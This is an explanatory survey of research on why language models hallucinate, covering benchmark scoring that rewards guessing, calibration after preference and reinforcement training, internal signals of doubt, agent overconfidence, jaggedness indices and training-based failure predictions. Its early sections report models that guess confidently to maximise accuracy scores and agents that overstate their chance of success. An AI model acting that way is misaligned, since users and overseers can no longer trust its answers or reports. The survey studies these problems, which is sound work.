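Kalai, Nachum and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower on it than a partly invented answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of their paper, published in *Nature*, gives an example from OpenAI's own models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong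 more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Answering is worthwhile when its expected score is above zero:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

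Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip.)

For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested four models released in 2025. They first asked the SimpleQA questions without mentioning any scoring rule. Then they added an agreement check, in which the model answered each question twice and another call to the same model compared the answers. The system abstained if they were inconsistent. The article reports each model's score with no penalty and with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, and the difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers. The percentages below come from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point.

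| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for the first three models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. Of the answers that passed, about 13% were still wrong for Gemini 3 Pro and about 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. These are mistakes that the model repeated, or at least judged consistent.

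When the question stated the scoring rule, all four models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, but not enough. Without the agreement check, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right, although the rule was to answer only when more than 75% confident.

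### Objections to the guessing argument

OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, claims that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Abstaining helps only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) derives the same confidence threshold for answering, and notes that it gives the model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that the model knows its chances of being right. This is the argument's main weakness for blind spots. If the output probabilities favour walking to the car wash by nine to one, answering still looks worthwhile at a threshold of 75%.

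It is also unclear how much leaderboards influence developers. Kalai and colleagues show that accuracy scores make an error-reducing method look worse, but developers weigh other things too. The frequent abstentions of GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that some developers have already accepted lower accuracy. The argument that scoring encourages guessing is stronger for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where the usual reward is one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so the incentive to guess is part of training.

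Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Users rarely state a threshold in ordinary requests, so a model that follows one in a test may still guess in everyday use. And grading each response only as right, wrong or no answer leaves out hedged replies such as "I would guess", which are often the most helpful.

Moon tested whether smaller open models follow a stated threshold. The main experiment used 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of training. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. An added instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

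The threshold had almost no effect. With the extra line, raising it from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, when under the rule they should have abstained more. A model with fixed estimates of its chances of being right should never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one, but in one version, decisions on 40% of the questions were inconsistent in this way. The average was 13.5%.

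The models' poor knowledge of their own chances of being right doesn't fully explain this. In a separate test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, and the threshold still barely affected whether they gave it. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to the supplied probability, but with their own answers they abstained only about three percentage points more often at the 90% threshold than at the 50% threshold.

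Training OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds helped little. At a threshold of 75%, which the training examples had not included, the model answered 1% of the questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered more than 90%. So frequent abstention under one prompt doesn't show that a model is estimating its chance of being right, or that it will abstain under another prompt.

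Other attempts to train one model for every threshold have also run into difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports two competing explanations from earlier work. One is that random thresholds make the training signal too noisy, and the other is that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every penalty at once.

### How training changes calibration

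Next-token pretraining favours calibrated probabilities. Suppose that, in contexts a model can't tell apart, one token follows 60% of the time and another 40%. The standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and its average is lowest when the model gives the two tokens 60% and 40%. A calibrated model can still produce falsehoods. For example, if it gives every date an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday, its probabilities are sensible, but any date it picks will almost certainly be wrong.

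Later training can weaken the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Moon found a similar change from preference training in all four open model families. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed.

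Temperature scaling can undo most of this increase. It divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and a constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. After Moon applied it, calibration was about as good as before preference training, and discrimination had barely changed. Preference training seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence without removing the information that separates right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling won't fix a blind spot, because it lowers confidence on right and wrong answers alike.

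One possible cause is that people prefer answers without hedges. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues that found the preference data used in training is biased against hedged text.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can push a model's confidence close to certainty. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and testing it on a 2024 competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and was high even on wrong answers.

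Suppose a model has two candidate answers, and the first is right with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. If it gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, it is right with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If it always gives the first answer, it is right with probability 0.6. Training that rewards only correctness therefore pushes the first answer's output probability towards 1, although its chance of being right is still 0.6. Repeated answers will then agree as well, so two of the three sources of confidence no longer indicate that the answer may be wrong.

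Developers can reward calibration directly. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, in which the model states a confidence q with each answer and the reward depends on both. The usual choice for the second part is the Brier score, the squared difference between q and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses it too. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

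p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The slope of the expected penalty with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected penalty is smallest when q equals p. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the penalty, the expected reward when q equals p is p². This rises with p, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* finds that existing methods improve calibration but reduce accuracy. But *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) claims that its own method, which reads confidence directly from the model instead of having it write a number, improves calibration and accuracy in mathematics and programming.

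Even a perfect version of this training can leave a blind spot. Suppose the model in the earlier example can't tell the two domains apart. The single confidence with the lowest Brier penalty over all 1,000 answers is then 90%, which is what the model already stated. The reward can teach the model to state a different confidence for each domain only if something inside the model distinguishes them.

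### Signs of doubt inside a model

Models carry some internal signs of missing knowledge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for these signs in Claude 3.5 Haiku by searching for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features promotes refusing to answer and is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress this group.

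When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises the name, its refusal features switch off, and it answers basketball. For the invented name Michael Batkin, the refusal features stay on and the model responds that it can't answer. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the features for known answers on the Batkin question, the model answered that he plays chess.

This suggests how a model can invent facts about real people. A name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model hasn't learned the particular fact requested. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write.

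Completely unfamiliar names are easier for recent models. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, 57 models received 200 invented species names and could reply "NA". The worst, a small Llama model, described 92% of them as if they existed. GPT-5 did so for 2.5% and Grok 4 for 4%. On SimpleQA, the same two models gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions when no scoring rule was stated. The comparison is loose because the species test invited abstention, but the contrast fits the idea that recognising a name makes a model more likely to answer.

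Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer or abstain in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of a reply such as "I don't know". The difference predicted whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

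Some of the questions had no answer, and others were missing a document needed to answer them. The models' preference for answering was generally weaker on these questions than on the rest, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but they still preferred to answer 27% of them. Nguyen and colleagues traced this preference to typically about 5% of a model's components. Earlier components strengthened the preference for answering, and later ones weakened it, but often not enough. A small separate program that used the activity of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did.

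So the models contained more information about unanswerable questions than their replies showed. This doesn't show that they contain a similar warning about the car wash question, because Nguyen and colleagues tested questions with something missing, and the car wash question includes everything needed to answer it.

Chen and colleagues asked whether a model would express doubt without special training. They trained a model with 318 million parameters only on Classical Chinese texts, then gave it 92 descriptions of real events, 92 of invented events, and 92 of real events with an invented detail. One description in the third group said that the poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination, which is true, and presented the art of flying, which is invented.

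Chen and colleagues measured the model's surprise by its perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to a text's tokens. Perplexity was 31 for real events, 75 for invented ones and 133 for the mixtures. Yet expressions of doubt were more common in outputs for familiar questions (8.3%) than for unfamiliar ones (3.5%). They attribute this to the training texts, in which ministers politely say they don't know before giving a detailed answer.

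They then repeated the tests on seven English and Japanese models. In total, six of the eight models had higher perplexity on invented history, and the exceptions were two small Japanese models. None of the eight expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. Given the start of a sentence about the population of Mars, the largest model, GPT-2 XL, completed it with a figure of 6.6 billion.

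The evidence for internal doubt is weaker than this contrast suggests. Perplexity measures how improbable the prompt's text is under the model, and a sentence about a poet who presents the art of flying is odd as well as false. The model could assign that sentence a low probability without any internal sign that its own continuation is wrong. Chen and colleagues detected doubt by counting set phrases, and their largest model had 1.56 billion parameters. Their results are consistent with the claim that learning to predict text doesn't by itself teach a model to express doubt, but they don't show whether this holds for larger models.

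### Predicting success on whole tasks

An AI agent may act many times before anyone checks the result, so the useful forecast is whether it will complete the task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after each task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time.

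Forecasts the agent made before starting the work tended to separate successes from failures better than an ordinary review afterwards, even though the agent could then inspect what it had done. The difference was not always statistically significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration. An agent that reviews its own solution may find the same reasoning convincing again, while asking for bugs at least directs it to evidence that the solution is wrong.

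In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most still predicted their successes better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this than others, although Claude models did improve. Models that reason before answering did no better than those that don't. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along.

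Barkan and colleagues also found that the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, but that the estimates were too optimistic. In Moon's experiments, by contrast, the threshold barely affected small models' decisions, even when Moon supplied the probability of being right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) is consistent with Barkan and colleagues' finding and covers a larger model, GPT-4o. Confidence read from GPT-4o's output predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. More capable models may therefore act on their confidence more consistently, which would make errors in that confidence more harmful.

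When Barkan and colleagues included earlier failures in the prompt, some models lowered their estimates of their own success and made much better decisions, while others remained as confident as before. A developer can also give a model's record to an assessor, a separate predictor of whether the model will succeed, instead of relying on the model's own estimate.

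## Uneven ability and what people expect of it

When a model gives no warning of a mistake, its users have to rely on their own idea of what it can do, which most people base on their experience with other people. Anyone who can solve competition mathematics can normally work out that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, so a user who has seen a model do the mathematics will expect it to work that out too. Researchers measure a model's jaggedness against this human pattern of abilities.

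### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of uneven ability to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, he observed that computers could surpass people at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic. High-level reasoning took relatively little computation and perception took a great deal, which he attributed to the long evolution of perception and movement.

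As a rough rule, Moravec's paradox implies that machines will have trouble with tasks that require seeing or moving. The rule is less useful for language models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, handled complex language tasks after a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which ordinary computers had done perfectly for decades.

The word "jagged" entered the discussion with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues that has since appeared in a journal. It reports an experiment that randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it.

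About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps, which ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. The consultants who used it completed 12.2% more steps, worked 25.1% faster and received quality ratings about 32% higher.

The other half of the consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 got it wrong when given the instructions and materials. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants made the right recommendation. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and with GPT-4 and the prompting materials, 60% did. The average drop across the two GPT-4 groups was 19 percentage points.

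That figure comes from one task that the researchers designed to make GPT-4 fail, so it doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants. GPT-4 is also long out of date. But the task resembled the cases the firm uses in its job interviews, so the experiment does show that professionals can accept a model's wrong answer when most of them would have avoided the error alone.

### The jaggedness index

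Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, the developer of Gemini, propose a way to turn jaggedness into a number. The first step puts each of a model's scores on a human scale:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score on a task, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of human scores. A z of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average.

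The second step clips extreme values. With a limit C of 3, any z above 3 becomes 3 and any z below −3 becomes −3. Otherwise a task such as multiplying long numbers, at which a machine can beat people by an enormous margin, would swamp all the others. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all N tasks:

J = √( (1/N) × Σ (z_i − z̄)² )

A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has an index of 0, and no model can exceed C. Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Gemini models from 2025 and two tests. AIME is a 15-question mathematics exam on which their human baseline averages 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles on which people average 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

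| Model | AIME score | z | ARC-AGI-1 score | z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. J is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or about 1.50, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47)/2 = 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tasks, and it counts as smoother because it improved more on the puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak.

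The index depends heavily on which tasks it includes. If the list had nine mathematics exams with a z of 1.99 and one puzzle test with a z of −1.02, the index for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be 3.01 × √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.90. Gemini 2.5 Pro would then look as smooth as Gemini 3 Pro without any change in the model.

The indices also depend on which people the models are compared with. The people in the AIME column are experts, while the puzzle scores appear to come from ordinary adults. Most adults would get few AIME questions right, so both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics if compared with them. The indices would then be 2.01 and 1.26, and would no longer reflect Gemini 3 Pro's improvement in mathematics.

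Lowering the limit to 2 would cut Gemini 3 Pro's index from 0.91 to 0.76 and leave Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged. Clipping causes a bigger problem on tasks that nearly everyone can do. Suppose people average 98% on a task with a standard deviation of 1 point. A model that scores 90% has a z of −8, and a model that fails every time has a z of −98, but both are clipped to −3. So on easy tasks, where a blind spot would surprise people most, the index can't distinguish a slight weakness from a total failure.

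Morris and colleagues offer the two tests only as an illustration and don't estimate the jaggedness of any real model. For a full profile, they suggest perhaps ten to twenty abilities from cognitive psychology, such as memory and reasoning, or a list of practical skills, or the tasks people actually use AI for. They note that too few categories would hide gaps and too many would be hard to read. (One catalogue of professional skills has about 14,000 entries.)

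### Jagged but not blind

A weakness that a system flags adds to its jaggedness but isn't a blind spot. For example, a text-only model might reply that it can't transcribe a recording. Jaggedness can also come entirely from strengths, as in a model that matches people at everything except chess, where it greatly exceeds them.

A perfectly smooth profile can also hide blind spots. Suppose a model and the average person both score 95% on each of ten tests. Every z is 0, so the index is 0, yet the model's errors might all fall on one kind of question. The models that Li and colleagues tested did much worse when the unstated requirement was that an object be present at the destination than when it was something else. A single "common sense" category would average these results together.

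Even by itself, the car wash question would not look extreme on this scale. In Wunderlich's survey, 71.5% of people got it right. A person scores 0 or 1 on a single question, so the standard deviation is √(0.715 × 0.285), or 0.45. A model that always fails therefore has a z of −0.715/0.45, or about −1.6, well short of the limit.

### AI or the human yardstick

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept" because it takes human ability as the standard. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth, even though no person is equally good at everything. On this view all intelligence is uneven, and people would seem jagged if language models were the standard.

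In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that one skill can often predict similar skills in people, but not in current AI. One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190 whatever their size. In 2025, all the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems altered this way.

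This result doesn't depend on how well people do, because it compares a model's answers to two versions of the same problem. The drop is therefore a property of the model, though the overall shape of an ability profile may be relative to people. Mitchell's contrast with people is less well supported, because irrelevant details distract people too and the essay includes no human scores on the altered problems.

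### Common factors in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which seems at first to contradict Mitchell. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

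Factor analysis and the related principal component analysis summarise such correlations. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. If K benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r with one another, this first component accounts for a share of

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Psychologists have long found a common factor of this kind in human test scores, where it typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found one that explained 90% of the variation across five benchmarks and 19 models. Part of that share reflects improvement over time, since newer models are better at nearly everything. After Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the correlations averaged 0.71 and the share fell to 77%, which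 matches the formula.

Other analyses differ on the number of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor accounting for 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a general factor accounting for 65.6% of the variation in their data and a weaker one for knowledge and writing. Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

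The choice of models and tests probably explains much of the disagreement. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that Burnell and colleagues had only 29 models, while Ilić and Gignac had a much larger collection, which Krakauer puts at 591.

Krakauer argues that specialised abilities lie beneath the common factor. Once he removed that factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24. The negative average is mostly a result of arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the common factor, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4. Two pairs that stayed clearly positive are better evidence, competition mathematics with advanced science questions (0.59) and school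 word problems with short programming tasks (0.53), but even this is tentative because the analysis covers only 19 models.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible reasons why benchmark scores share a common factor. A single underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark scores.

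In Epoch AI's own data, the first component accounts for about half of the variation, and a second is of borderline significance. Models score high on the second if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, the post treats this as slight evidence that models' abilities depend on where developers invest. If that is right, gaps should remain wherever developers have not invested.

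A common factor is compatible with Mitchell's complaint because the factor compares models with one another, not with people. Suppose every model learns to solve olympiad problems before it learns that the car has to be at the car wash. Stronger models would do at least as well on both tasks, and one factor could describe all the models. But anyone who expected the car wash question to be easier would be wrong about every model that had learned to solve only the olympiad problems.

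Factors also reveal almost nothing about narrow gaps. If every model fails the same questions, all their scores drop by the same amount and the correlations don't change. A gap in a single model is hard to see too. Suppose the common factor explains 90% of the variation on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The unexplained part then has a standard deviation of √0.1 × 15, or about 5 points, so a model could fail every question of a type that makes up 5% of the benchmark without standing out.

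### What people infer from a right answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people use the answers they have seen a model give to predict how it will do on other questions. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, most of them from MMLU.

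For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. The revisions people did make followed consistent patterns, and a small language model trained on their judgments could predict whether a given pair would lead to one with an AUROC of 0.81. It predicted that people revise more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colour had little effect on expectations for a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer had a larger effect.

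These inferences are reasonable for a person but can fail badly for a model. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly worked out a quantity from economics. This raised people's confidence that it could evaluate a short arithmetic expression, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also tracked which positions three people held in a football match, then failed a nearly identical question.

Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can serve its users worse. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who recognises the first model's limits asks it only arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers. A user who concludes that the second model can do all mathematics, and asks it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, gets wrong answers to a third of them.

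To test this on eight real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted expectations with the models' actual answers. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the chance of success that people would expect, the score for a question is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

They then divided the average by its highest possible value. The weight α sets the penalty for trusting a wrong answer. An α of 1 suits someone who will use a model when at least 50% confident, and an α of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% confident. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569. At the 99% threshold it had the worst, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

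The difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is very small, especially for a result based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and predicted expectations. With α at 99, wrong answers account for almost the whole score, so the score is close to 1 minus the chance of success people expected on the questions the model got wrong. That chance was a little over 60% for every model. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4's mistakes were no easier to foresee than those of much weaker models. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and people's expectations may have changed since.

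Respondents in this survey had seen only one answer. The consultants could inspect GPT-4's reasoning on the task itself and question it, and many still accepted the wrong recommendation. Consultants without AI spent about 38 minutes on the case, those with GPT-4 spent about 31, and those who also had the prompting materials spent about 26.

Graders who did not know the right answer then rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average was 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4 alone and 7.3 with GPT-4 and the prompting materials. AI raised the ratings even of wrong recommendations, so a manager judging the reports by their arguments would have had less reason to doubt them. Consultants given the prompting materials were wrong most often, although the difference between them and the other GPT-4 users was significant only at the 10% level.

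Morris and colleagues warn of the same kind of overtrust, in which users who see a model excel at something difficult overestimate its weakest abilities. They suggest publishing a jaggedness profile with each model, but concede that it might confuse people, and they have not tested whether it helps. A profile of ten or twenty broad abilities would also be too coarse to warn users about specific failures like the car wash example.

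## Predicting failures from what a model was trained to do

A profile of test scores covers only tasks that someone has already tested. Knowing how developers trained a model might point to weaknesses before anyone tests for them. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a method and tried it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### From training to predictions

The method starts with a model's training objective, training distribution and architecture. For GPT-4, the objective was mainly next-token prediction. The training distribution is the range of examples a model learns from and how often each kind appears. GPT-4's consisted of text from the Internet. Its architecture, a type of neural network called a transformer, limits what the model can compute.

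Together these define the problem the model had to solve during training. A researcher works out which habits would help solve it, looks for tasks on which the same habits would cause errors, and tests the model on them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this computational-level analysis, which studies the problem a system solves and leaves open how it does so.

McCoy and colleagues left preference training out of their analysis because it is much shorter than next-token pretraining and, they guessed, does less to shape a model. They predicted that a model will do better at a common task than at a rare one that is no more complex. They also predicted that it will do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer and probability shouldn't matter, and that probable input will help too, but less.

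They made the first prediction because a common task gives the model more examples to learn from. They expected an input's rarity to matter less, because a rare input causes trouble only when the model needed experience with that particular input. The probability of the answer matters whenever the model is at all unsure, which is nearly always.

All three claims are about relative difficulty for a language model, not about what it can't do. McCoy and colleagues therefore used plain prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, although they knew such reasoning often improves accuracy.

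### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, turns "Stay" into "Fgnl". To decode it, a person moves each letter back 13 places, so F wraps around past A to S, g becomes t, n becomes a, and l becomes y. The procedure is the same for every shift and message, so anyone who can decode one shift should be able to decode the others.

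Some shift ciphers appear in training data much more often than others. People use rot-13, a shift of 13, to hide spoilers in online forums, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the simplest example. These are the three most common shifts in C4, a large collection of web text, where rot-13 is about 60 times as common as a shift of 2. If task frequency matters, a model should do well on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and badly on the shifts in between.

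GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences written in a shift cipher with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on each of the other 22 shifts, although the prompt always named the shift and included an example.

Bayes' rule explains why the probability of the answer should matter too. If x is the coded message and y is a possible decoding, then

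P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × P(y)

P(y) is the probability of the sentence as a piece of text, and P(x | y) is the probability that the sentence would produce this code. For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, P(x | y) is 1 for the right sentence and 0 for all others, so P(y) makes no difference. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly also gives some wrong sentences a P(x | y) above 0, so its choice of sentence can depend on P(y).

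Suppose the message is "Well, if they don't code, so be it." In rot-13, "code" is "pbqr" and "come" is "pbzr", which differ by one letter. Say the model gives "pbqr" a probability of 0.9 if the word was "code" and 0.02 if it was "come", and that "come" is 100 times as probable as "code" in this sentence. The odds of "come" against "code" are then

(0.02 × 100) : (0.9 × 1) = 2 : 0.9

The model gives the wrong word a probability of 69%. If the message had contained "come", the same model would have been right with a probability above 99.9%. A tester who used only ordinary sentences would conclude that it knew the cipher. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model computes these two quantities separately, only that the problem has this form.)

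This argument also predicts which wrong answer a model will give. To check, McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each of their ordinary sentences with an unlikely word spelled similarly, then encoded the result in rot-13. When decoding, both models produced the original word more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 decoded "of their owl" as "of their own" and "otters" as "others".

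Such errors are hard to notice because the wrong answer reads better than the right one. On rarer shifts, GPT-4's answers often had nothing to do with the message. With a shift of 10, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Its answers for that shift were on average 68.4 single-character edits away from the correct text, compared with 3.4 for rot-13. This also fits the formula, since a model that has learned less about the cipher relies more on P(y).

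### The results for GPT-4

To vary the probability of the answers, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from an online news service. They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length to make a less probable set, then shuffled the words of that set to make a very improbable one. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | What differed | Probable or common | Improbable or rare |
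|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | Probability of the answer | 83% | 28% |
| Translate English into Pig Latin | Frequency of the variant | 42% | 23% |
| Join the first or the second letters of words | Frequency of the task | 76% | 3% |
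| Calculate (9/5)x + 32 or (7/5)x + 31 | Frequency of the task | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words in alphabetical or reverse order | Frequency of the task | 80% | 32% |
| Encode in rot-13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

Pig Latin is a children's language game that moves the consonants at the start of each word to the end and adds "ay". Its variants differ only in what they add to words that begin with a vowel, so the drop from 42% to 23% comes from a small change in the rule. The more common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

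These results are from a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that answered without writing out any steps, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. They are useful because they show that the analysis correctly picked the harder member of each pair.

### What changed with reasoning models

OpenAI trained its o1 model with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. OpenAI hides this reasoning from the user but reports its length in tokens. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested a preview version of o1 on some of the same tasks.

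The largest improvement was on rare tasks. GPT-4 correctly joined the second letters of words only 3% of the time, while o1 did so 99.9% of the time and scored 100% with first letters. On the original questions, o1 scored similarly on the common and rare versions of all five tasks in this comparison.

Differences can be hard to see when scores are close to 100%, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answers were probable sentences, but did worse on 12 than on 13 when the answers were improbable.

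The newer model, o1, was much better than GPT-4 overall, but by two measures it was no less sensitive to how probable the answer was. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, a gap of 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. Its ratio of right to wrong answers was about 13 times as high for probable sentences as for improbable ones, compared with about 7 times for GPT-4.

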